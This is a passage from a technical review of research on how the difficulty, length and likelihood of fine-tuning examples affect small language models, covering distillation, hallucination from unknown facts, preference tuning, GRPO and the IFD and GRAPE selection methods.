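A few thousand examples may be too few to learn long reasoning from. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned models on between 8,000 and 220,000 math problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, accuracy had dropped in every model family and at every size. Gemma-3-1B lost about three quarters of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%.

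With more data, the models recovered, and the larger ones did so sooner. The 14B model passed its starting point with 16,000 examples and reached 66% with 32,000, the point at which the 1.5B model first edged above its own baseline. Two of the smallest models never got back to where they had started. After 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B was at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B at 15%, down from 24%. (Reinforcement learning afterwards did bring the 0.5B model above its original score.)

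Luo and colleagues attribute the recovery to the additional data, but they also raised the batch size from 8 to 128 as the data grew, and cut the epochs from four to two. With these settings, every run made between 3,000 and 4,000 updates, so the recovery didn't come from longer training. It could have come from the greater variety of examples or from the larger batches, which make each update less erratic. Kajitsuka's finding that fewer, larger updates did less damage makes the batch size explanation plausible. A run with 8,000 examples and large batches would help separate the two effects.

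*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest controlled comparison. One teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered every prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. The students were Qwen2.5 models without prior instruction tuning, trained for one epoch on either 1.3 million general examples or 300,000 math examples. The table shows how many points a student gained or lost by training on the reasoning responses instead of the ordinary ones.

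| Student and data | General, open-ended | General, multiple-choice | Math, open-ended | Math, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, general data | +16.4 | −6.1 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| 1.5B, general data | +23.5 | −0.2 | +19.6 | +14.8 |
| 3B, general data | +12.5 | +3.6 | +15.5 | +10.6 |
| 7B, general data | +14.0 | +5.2 | +21.3 | +21.8 |
| 0.5B, math data | −23.6 | −14.9 | −5.3 | −8.2 |
| 1.5B, math data | −12.5 | −8.1 | +3.2 | +2.2 |
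| 3B, math data | −11.2 | −0.5 | +12.0 | +7.0 |
| 7B, math data | −6.1 | +6.6 | +14.0 | +8.4 |

At 1.5B and 3B, the disadvantage that Li's team found on math disappears with either dataset. At 0.5B, long reasoning hurt the model on all four kinds of test when the data was all math, but helped it on three of the four when the data was general, so the model's size alone doesn't explain the harm. The general dataset is both larger and more varied, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference.

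Long reasoning takes more compute even where it helps, because the responses are 5 to 20 times as long. At equal training compute, Boizard and colleagues generally got better results from a larger student trained on ordinary responses than from a smaller one trained on long reasoning. For someone who can choose the model's size, this may matter more than whether long reasoning harms small models.

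Some 1.5B models also reason well. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on long reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues used it as one of their teachers, and it solved at least 2,113 of the 4,000 MATH problems they gave it. It has the same base model as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, so it is a math specialist, and Li's team found that training on long chains hurts specialists of this size less.

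### More epochs instead of more examples

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on long chains of thought. They kept the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how often each example appeared. They then averaged the models' accuracy on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

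| Epochs and examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, 51,200 examples | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 epochs, 6,400 examples | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 32 epochs, 1,600 examples | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 epochs, 400 examples | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Repetition more than doubled the accuracy of all three models. One reason is that Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one epoch, even with 30,000 tokens available, but finished 89% after 32 epochs. A model that scores badly after brief training on long chains may be able to follow the reasoning but not yet have learned to finish it. The 4B model peaked earlier than the other two and then lost more than half of its best score, so smaller models may need more care in choosing when to stop training. The smallest model tested was 4B, so whether repetition would help a 0.5B model is unknown.

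Kopiczko and colleagues also came close to testing the effect of problem difficulty. They trained Olmo3-7B on an 8B teacher's solutions that ended in wrong answers. These solutions probably came from harder problems than the correct ones did. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model scored slightly higher on GPQA and AIME 2024 than it did when trained on correct solutions, and slightly lower on AIME 2025, so training on problems the teacher couldn't solve apparently didn't harm the student.

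### Which sizes and which kind of complexity?

The harm from long chains of thought depends on the model's size and the training data. At 0.5B and 1B, training on math alone has lowered scores even with hundreds of thousands of examples, although the 0.5B model did benefit from a large and varied dataset. Models between 1.5B and 3B have done worse with long chains than with short ones when trained on a few thousand math problems, but not when trained on much larger sets. From 7B upward, long chains have usually worked better than short ones, though training on a small dataset can still lower a model's scores.

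The only sign that complex instructions harm small models is the chart for models with 14 and 70 million parameters. In both studies, more complex instructions improved the scores of models with 1B parameters or more, though GPT-4 was always the judge and the scores weren't corrected for length. Nobody seems to have given small models more complex instructions while keeping the responses equally long. Tree-Instruct's method could supply the instructions for such a test, which would best be run on models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters.

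## Why would examples beyond a model's reach do harm?

A training example affects a model only through the changes it causes in the parameters, and unlikely tokens push harder on the model than likely ones. To predict the next token, a model first gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. It then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the token that really comes next, the loss on it is

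−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(zⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to the correct token's logit is

−1 + p_y = −(1 − p_y)

The gradient therefore has size 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.10 for a token with probability 0.9. If a tenth of a response's tokens have probability 0.01 and the rest have probability 0.9, that tenth accounts for slightly more than half of the summed gradient sizes.

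A large push is also how a model corrects its mistakes, so it isn't harmful in itself. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied when large pushes help by training models with the loss 1 − p instead of −log p. The size of the gradient is then p(1 − p), which is 0.01 for the unlikely token and 0.09 for the likely one. The researchers also tried the ordinary loss with tokens below a probability of 0.2 left out. The math and medical scores below are averages over five and ten tests, respectively. The puzzles, whose letters are drawn with keyboard characters, are scored by exact match.

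| Task and model | Average token probability before training | Score before training | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, unlikely tokens dropped | Loss 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 18.6 | 35.1 | | 35.0 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | | 0 |

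In math, training on the unlikely tokens prevented most of the improvement the models could have made, and the least likely tenth caused most of the harm. A math model already predicts most of a solution, so the tokens to which it assigns low probability may often be errors or arbitrary choices of wording. In the puzzles, nearly every token is unlikely, so a model learns nothing from a loss that gives unlikely tokens little weight.

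The explanation fits the results across model sizes less well. The team also trained three general models on a mixture that included Evol-Instruct examples. If unlikely tokens did the most harm to small models, the loss 1 − p should have helped the smallest one most. Instead, the length-corrected win rate of 1 − p against the ordinary loss rose with size, from 41.0% at 3B to 49.6% at 7B and 57.5% at 14B. The learning rate and batch size also fell as the models got larger, so size may not be the only cause. The harm seems to depend on whether the unlikely tokens are noise or something the model needs to learn, and the gradient is equally large in both cases.

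### Is the model too small to hold it all?

The idea that hard examples use up a small model's capacity goes back to *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced FLAN. The team trained models of five sizes on about 40 language tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on types of task not used in training. Instruction tuning clearly helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion worse. The team suggested that learning the 40 tasks might fill a small model's entire capacity, leaving no room for following new instructions.

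They offered this only as a possibility and didn't test it. The paper describes one training recipe for all the models, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and a recipe that suits a 137B model may work poorly for a 422M one. The tasks were also mostly conventional ones such as classification and translation, so the result is weak evidence about complex examples in particular.

Later small models have gained a good deal from instruction tuning. Pythia-1B's average grade in the Star-Agents tests more than doubled after training on Alpaca. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 38.8% to 50.5%. These tests don't hold out whole types of task as FLAN's did, so they don't refute the original finding, but they do show that a model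 far below 8B has enough capacity to learn to follow instructions.

Kaplan's team also tested capacity directly by teaching the 1.5B model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. When the places had random codes for names, the model learned all million facts, and its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by at most 4 points. When the invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", that accuracy fell by 39 points. If a lack of capacity had caused the forgetting, the model should have forgotten about as much in both cases.

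The experiment may not have come near the model's limit, though. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts take under 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. But by the same arithmetic, a few thousand complex examples seem unlikely to fill the model. A small network might still lack the capacity to carry out the computation that a response requires, which storing facts doesn't test.

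### Facts the model doesn't know

A response may contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on it trains the model to state something it has no basis for, which might teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

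The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown facts made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model began to memorize them. Across all the runs, test accuracy closely followed the formula

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known share) − 8.3 · (unknown share)

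where each share is the part of the training set that consists of known or unknown examples the model has learned. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model got only 55.8% of the questions right whose answers it had known best, down from 95.6% at the early stopping point.

Training only on the facts the model knew best wasn't ideal either. The model then scored 40.5% on the full test, compared with 43.6% after training on facts it only sometimes got right.

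Another experiment by Gekhman's team separates the effect of the instruction from that of the response. The team kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% however long training went on, whereas with the real answers it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. But the model answered fewer questions as training continued, so its correct answers fell from about 36% to 34% of all questions. Even so, most of the harm from longer training came from the answers, since the questions were the same in both cases.

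Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a similar effect with ordinary instructions and long responses. They split each response into separate claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B could recall each factual claim by asking it questions. Then they trained the model on three versions of the responses, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same, and checked what it wrote about 500 people.

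| Share of factual claims the model knew | Claims in its biographies that were supported | Number of supported claims | Biographies it refused to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The instructions were identical, so they can't explain the difference. But part of the improvement in the first row comes from that model refusing to write about obscure people, and it also stated the fewest correct facts. Training on known facts seems to have made the model more cautious, but not necessarily more knowledgeable.

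Researchers disagree about why unknown facts do harm. Gekhman's team think the model learns a habit of answering without knowing. Part of their evidence is that the damage spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training data. Kaplan's team think new facts interfere with similar old ones. In a test with 10,000 invented facts, forgetting rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities. A general habit of guessing should have done equal damage regardless of the names. Both explanations could be true, since Kaplan's team measured forgetting within a single kind of fact, while Gekhman's team included unrelated kinds.

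Small models presumably know fewer facts, so more of any given dataset would be unknown to them. This explanation would therefore fit the concern about small models, but none of these studies compares how much harm the same responses do to models of different sizes. The explanation also covers only some complex examples, since a request for a poem with six constraints may be very demanding without requiring any new facts.

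### Style without ability

A weaker model may learn to copy the look of a strong teacher's answers without learning to work them out. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5B to 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the trained model did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%, and the 13B model's from 20% to 15%. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more of the same data didn't.

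This resembles the results of selecting by IFD, which raised scores from judge models but lowered scores on checkable tasks. However, Gudibande's team varied the amount of data, not its difficulty. They attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between chatty training data and the tests, which is a simpler explanation than a lack of ability. When they trained the same models on 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. Those examples also came from ChatGPT, so a stronger teacher's answers aren't harmful in themselves.

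Copying a teacher's behavior can also do little to help a much larger student. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a 32B coding model with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used every kind of action its teacher used, but its successful runs shared only slightly more of the teacher's tool-use patterns than its failed runs did (20.4% versus 19.3%).

A more direct way to test whether a student model can use a solution is to show it the beginning and let it finish. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 correct math solutions, revealing 25%, 50% or 75% of each. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85.5%, and one with 4 billion 91.9%. On the half of the solutions that the smallest model found harder to continue, success rose from 48.0% at 0.6B to 84.8% at 4B. Some of that rise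 is expected, because the researchers chose this half using the smallest model's results, and its low scores there were partly due to chance.

Some correct solutions are less usable than others for a small model, but that doesn't mean they do harm. A small model that can't finish a solution today might learn to by training on it.

### Are small models more fragile?

The last explanation is that long pretraining may make a small model harder to fine-tune. Developers often pretrain small models on far more text than their size seems to call for, because small models are cheap to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After instruction tuning on Anthropic's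 dialogue data, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and about 2% worse on several standard tests, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each version.

They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of much smaller models, the damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. Damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate grew in the same way. A lower rate did less damage, but the model sometimes learned less too.

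The saved versions of OLMo-1B differ in learning rate as well as number of tokens, because the rate fell during pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the growing sensitivity to that fall. The fall can't be the only cause, because Springer's team also trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and still found the effect.

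They saw no such decline in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the 1B model, so the 7B model may not have been trained long enough for the decline to start. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Fragility would make any large update riskier, and hard examples contain more of the unlikely tokens that cause the largest updates. Hard examples therefore plausibly do the most damage to heavily pretrained small models, but this remains a guess because Springer's team didn't vary the difficulty of the examples.

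### Could the IFD gap detect the harm?

None of the five explanations predicts that a complex instruction is harmful by itself. The training loss covers only the response, so a hard instruction does harm mainly through the response paired with it. The capacity explanation is a partial exception, because a wide variety of instructions could use up the model's capacity even if each response were easy.

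| Explanation | Source of the harm | Effect of preferring a wide IFD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large updates from unlikely tokens | The response | Avoids noise that neither model predicts, but favors tokens that only the large model predicts |
| Limited capacity | The training set as a whole | None, because the gap scores each example separately |
| Unknown facts | The response | Avoids facts that neither model knows, but favors facts that only the large model knows |
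| Style without ability | The response | Unclear, because the score averages over style and content |
| Fragility | The model's pretraining and the size of the updates | None |

Unknown facts are the most serious problem for selecting data by the gap. One question in Gekhman's data is "Where is Benedict located?", and the model did not know the answer, Hubbard County. A small model that doesn't know it might have an IFD score of 0.50, since the question makes place names more likely, while a large model that does know it might score 0.05. (These scores are invented.) The gap of 0.45 would make the example look ideal for the small model. The example is at best neutral, and harmful once the model has memorized it, according to Gekhman's evidence.

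The small model's own probabilities are a better warning. Becker's team tested an existing method that removes claims to which the model gives a low probability. It raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 45.1%, with three refusals and almost the same number of correct facts. Asking the model questions about each claim raised the share to 56.2%, but with 252 refusals and about half as many correct facts. A selection rule could similarly score each example with the small model alone, or ask it the question several times and drop the example if it never answers correctly. Either check would probably exclude the Hubbard County example, which the difficulty gap would select.

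## How hard should the examples be for a given model?

Dropping every example the target model can never answer would set an upper limit on difficulty but wouldn't show which of the remaining examples are best. Several teams have studied this by training the same model on easier and harder parts of one dataset. Their results differ, partly because the best difficulty depends on the amount of data and the kind of training.

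### Easy examples for hard tests

In 2024, easy data looked nearly sufficient. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were interested in subjects so hard that even experts mislabel the training data. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data:

share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

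Each term is the model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, or without training. If these accuracies were 48%, 50% and 40%, respectively, training on easy questions would recover 80% of the gain from training on hard ones. On science questions, trivia and grade-school math, the share was usually between 70% and 100%. It fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, Llama-2-70B recovered 74% of the gain after training on 8th-grade questions and 57% after training on 3rd-grade ones.

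Hase's team typically used only ten examples in the prompt or 160 for fine-tuning. They think the easy examples brought out knowledge the models already had. Their smallest model had 7 billion parameters, and a 1B model may have less knowledge to bring out.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less encouraging result. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to six public tests and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together:

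P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

One study split each test into ten difficulty bands, trained models of 1B to 14B parameters on one band at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring bands. It sometimes made a model worse on bands much easier or harder than the one it was trained on, and no band helped consistently at every level.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of difficulty. Hase's team relied mostly on human measures such as school grade, but Kordi's team found that such measures are a poor guide to what is hard for models. Answer length, for instance, had a correlation of 0.56 with difficulty on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

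### The best difficulty rises with the data budget

In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first divided three datasets into thirds by the length of the reference solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third and found a different pattern for each dataset. The first two rows show accuracy on math problems, and the last shows accuracy on MMLU.

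| Dataset | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

They then varied difficulty and quantity together. They sorted OpenMath into seven ranges by solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to 16,000–20,000, and trained a 1.5B and a 7B model on 1,000 to 128,000 examples from one range at a time. For a fixed number of examples, accuracy rose with difficulty up to a peak and then fell. As the number of examples grew, the peak moved toward harder ones. The 7B model could use a wider range of difficulties than the 1.5B model. The same pattern held for Llama-3.2-3B in math and for the 1.5B model on science questions.

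Since length is a rough measure of difficulty, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two others.

| Measure of difficulty | Best range with few examples | Best range with many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's loss on the solution | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Failure rate of a 72B math model | 0% to 25% | 25% to 50% |

The perplexity of the best examples rose from about 2 to between 3.3 and 4.1. The second row is relevant to the idea behind the IFD gap because difficulty was measured with a much larger model than the one being trained. Even with plenty of data, the best problems were those the 72B model solved at least half the time. This supports choosing examples that the large model can solve, but it doesn't show that a wide gap between the models is useful.

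The experiments don't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Each model was trained on each example once, in batches of 64, so 1,000 examples gave only 16 updates and 128,000 gave 2,000. Kopiczko's team got much better results by repeating a small set of long solutions than by going through a large set once. With repetition, hard examples might become worthwhile with fewer examples. The comparison also holds the number of examples constant rather than the number of tokens. The longest solutions are at least 16 times as long as the shortest, so one could train on many more easy examples with the same computation, which would favor easier data.

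### Why would it rise?

To find the cause, Liu's team used a program that generates grade-school math problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned it on problems of one difficulty at a time. The test had 50 problems for each number of operations from 2 to 20.

Fine-tuning on easy problems improved the model on easy tests and made it worse on harder ones. Fine-tuning on a small set of very hard problems made it worse at every level, including the level it had trained on. With more examples, the hard problems began to improve its results on hard tests. The best difficulty was lower for a weaker model trained only on problems with up to 6 operations. Format and quality were the same throughout and the results are averages over three random seeds, so this is cleaner evidence than the experiments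 on real data.

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with two gaps. The generalization gap is how much worse a model does on new problems of the kind it trained on than on the training problems themselves. The extrapolation gap is the further loss from moving to the test problems, which may be harder. Harder training data widens the first gap and narrows the second, while more data narrows the first. An invented formula shows the effect. Let d be the difficulty, n the number of examples in thousands, and the total gap

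d/√n + 16/d

With 1,000 examples the total is smallest at a difficulty of 4. With 16,000 examples it is smallest at 8.

The team also gives a formal bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

test loss ≤ training loss + C · √[(KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)] + C · TV

Here n is the actual number of examples and C is the largest possible loss. KL measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. If KL stays fixed, quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves the square root.

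The bound doesn't imply that harder examples increase KL, and Liu's team call their use of it interpretive. The TV term is a bigger problem because it doesn't reflect that problems with 15 operations are more like those with 16 than problems with 3 are. In the synthetic experiments, a training set whose problems all have the same number of operations matches one of the 19 levels in the test, so TV is 18/19 whether that number is 3 or 15. The support for the explanation therefore comes from the experiments, not the bound.

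Another of their experiments connects difficulty to unlikely tokens. They trained with a method that has the same gradient as the loss 1 − p, which gives unlikely tokens little weight. It did better than the ordinary loss when there were too few examples for their difficulty, but the ordinary loss overtook it as the data grew. The two methods used different learning rates, so the exact amount of data at which this happened isn't very informative. Still, unlikely tokens seem to be less harmful when there are enough examples.

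### How much hard data can a model use in preference tuning?

Preference tuning, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, usually follows instruction tuning. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−log σ(β · (r_better − r_worse))

where r is how much training has raised the log-probability of a response, β is a constant, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the better response.

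In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by its loss under models trained only on other pairs. They sorted about 7,000 pairs from easy to hard, trained Qwen2.5 models on them in that order, and tracked the quality of the models' answers. They did ten runs per model size and fitted a curve to the results. The curve peaked after the easiest 63.7% of the pairs for the 3B model, 71.2% for the 7B model, and 81.3% for the 14B model.

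In a sorted run, the harder examples come after more training, so overtraining could also explain why performance peaks and then declines. To test this, Gao's team trained four models of 7B to 9B parameters on only the easiest half, roughly, of two datasets, in random order. These models did about as well as ones trained in sorted order, and better than ones trained on all the data. In a 7B model, changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into each batch didn't prevent the decline.

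It is less clear whether the hardest pairs are too hard or just mislabeled. The researchers swapped the two responses in the hardest 40% of pairs and the results didn't improve, but a swap would help only if most of those pairs were mislabeled. In the three easiest pairs they print, the rejected response is babyish and full of giggles. In one of the three hardest, the preferred response gushes about the World Cup and the rejected one is a plain "Yes." A pair like this may be difficult simply because its label contradicts the others, in which case a larger model would gain nothing by learning it.

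The models mostly agreed on what was easy. Four models between 2B and 9B, each trained ten times, learned 300 test pairs in a consistent order. Part of the agreement between small and large Qwen models is expected by chance. Since 81.3% of pairs count as easy for the 14B model, about 81% of the 3B model's easy pairs would also be easy for the 14B model even if the two models' difficulty rankings were unrelated. The remaining differences mattered a little, because a 7B model did slightly worse when trained in a 3B model's order than in its own.

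Filtering by difficulty can also remove many of the examples on one subject. Mistral-7B reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.1% when trained on the easiest half of the larger dataset, compared with 15.1% when trained on all of it. But it solved only 14.5% of GSM8K's math problems, compared with 30.4%. Gao's team attribute the drop to the filter removing many math examples and to the model often giving the right answer in the wrong format. Training on the easiest 60% of the data instead raised the GSM8K score to 28.6%.

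### Reinforcement learning without the hardest problems

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

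In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO after brief instruction tuning. The problems came from MATH, where each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy after training on levels 1–3 | Accuracy after training on all levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| 1.5B | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| 3B | About 47 | About 47 |

Leaving out the hard problems also cut the number of training steps by more than half. The 1.5B model even scored higher on the hard levels it hadn't trained on than it did after training on the full set, with 29.0% instead of 24.9% at level 4 and 14.9% instead of 12.5% at level 5. Training on a random set the same size as the easy one gave worse results than training on the full set, so the gain didn't come from the shorter training.

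These differences are small. The test has 2,680 problems, so chance alone could account for the 1.8-point difference at 1.5B if each result comes from a single run. The 2.8-point difference at 0.5B is less likely to be due to chance.

If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all four of its answers will be wrong about two thirds of the time. If only correctness were rewarded, those groups of four would have no effect on training. But Yadav and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting and penalized answers that were very short or cut off. When all four answers are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences in these other rewards into full-sized advantages, so the models may have learned mainly about formatting and length from the hardest problems. The 768-token limit was also tight, and at level 5 the 1.5B model failed to give a readable answer 18.1% of the time.

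Hard problems might be useful if the model could generate more answers per problem and write longer ones. Kordi's team cites a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which training with GRPO on the hardest examples beat training with it on all of them. The results don't necessarily conflict if the models in that study sometimes solved their hardest examples.

The case for dropping unsolved problems is weaker in instruction tuning, because the dataset supplies a worked solution to learn from.

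### Responses the model already finds likely

The work so far varies the difficulty of whole examples. Another approach keeps the instructions fixed and looks for the responses that suit the target model best. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, introduced GRAPE, which collects several responses to each instruction and keeps the one the target model finds most likely. (The formula uses the probability of the whole response, which would favor short ones unless one divides the log-probability by length.)

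The main controlled test used about 80,000 coding, math and logic problems. Six models supplied solutions, and the team discarded solutions with wrong answers. The table shows averages of nine coding and math scores.

| Target model | Original responses | Llama-3.1-405B's responses | Three times as many, chosen at random | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
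| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE did best for every model, including the 3B one. (Its lead with Qwen is probably overstated. Two of the nine scores for the original responses are identical to those of Llama-3.2-3B, which looks like a copying error. Without them the lead is about 7 points instead of 11.6.)

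A second experiment, on 350,000 instructions from public datasets, compared likely responses with random and unlikely ones. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.4 on four tests when trained on the most likely responses, 43.2 on random ones and 42.1 on the least likely. The order was the same for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Because the tests have checkable answers, the evidence for GRAPE doesn't depend on a judge's preference for length, unlike much of the evidence for IFD.

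But likelihood alone isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on responses written by an already tuned copy of the same base model. These responses should be very likely under the base model, yet Llama-3.2-3B's average score fell from 20.3 to 15.1, a drop they attribute to the responses' lack of variety.

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared teacher models instead of individual responses. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five base models of 1.5B to 4B parameters on the answers. Within a family, the largest teacher often wasn't the best. Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than the 405B version. But Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best teachers overall, so a small student doesn't always need a small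 teacher.

Xu's team explain this by compatibility, which they measure by the base model's average loss on a teacher's responses. Their score for a teacher combines this loss with a quality rating of the responses, and it predicted the results better than almost all the other measures they tried. All the results come from GPT judges, which probably affects some comparisons. GPT-4 was the worst teacher in one of them, and the team suspect its short answers were the reason.

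Response quality still matters with a compatible teacher. Xu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write five responses to each instruction and a separate model rate them. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 17.4 when trained on the best-rated responses and 15.1 when trained on the worst-rated.

### Does this conflict with selecting by IFD?

GRAPE selects responses with a low conditioned loss, while the IFD score is high when the conditioned loss is close to the direct loss. But the two methods usually select different things, as Zhang and colleagues point out for perplexity-based selection in general. IFD is used to select which instructions to keep, with their original responses, while GRAPE selects a response for each instruction that is kept. One could keep demanding instructions and pair each with a correct response that has a high probability under the target model.

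GRAPE and IFD do conflict when both choose among responses to one instruction. Suppose one correct response has a conditioned loss of 0.8 and a direct loss of 1.6, and another has a conditioned loss of 1.5 and a direct loss of 1.7. GRAPE picks the first because its conditioned loss is lower, while IFD picks the second because its perplexity ratio is higher (0.82 versus 0.45).

Star-Agents makes this kind of choice. The IFD gap can't exceed the small model's IFD score, so selecting for wide gaps will often exclude the responses GRAPE would keep. Selecting by IFD did worse than random selection in the Star-Agents experiments, and so did selecting the least likely responses in GRAPE's. Both results suggest that a small model learns more from a familiar solution than from an unfamiliar one. One could compare the gap with GRAPE directly by selecting from a single pool of correct responses, once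 by the widest gap and once by the lowest loss, and training the same model on each selection.

The experiments by Liu's team seem to show the opposite, since the best loss for training examples rose with the amount of data. But the team compared solutions to different problems. An example's loss can be high because the problem is hard or because the solution is written in an unfamiliar way, and a larger budget may justify including high-loss examples only when the problem is hard.

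### What to do with a 1B to 3B model

No formula gives the best difficulty for a particular model and dataset, and Liu and colleagues leave the search for a cheap method to future work. At this size, though, short training runs are affordable, so one can find a good range by trial:

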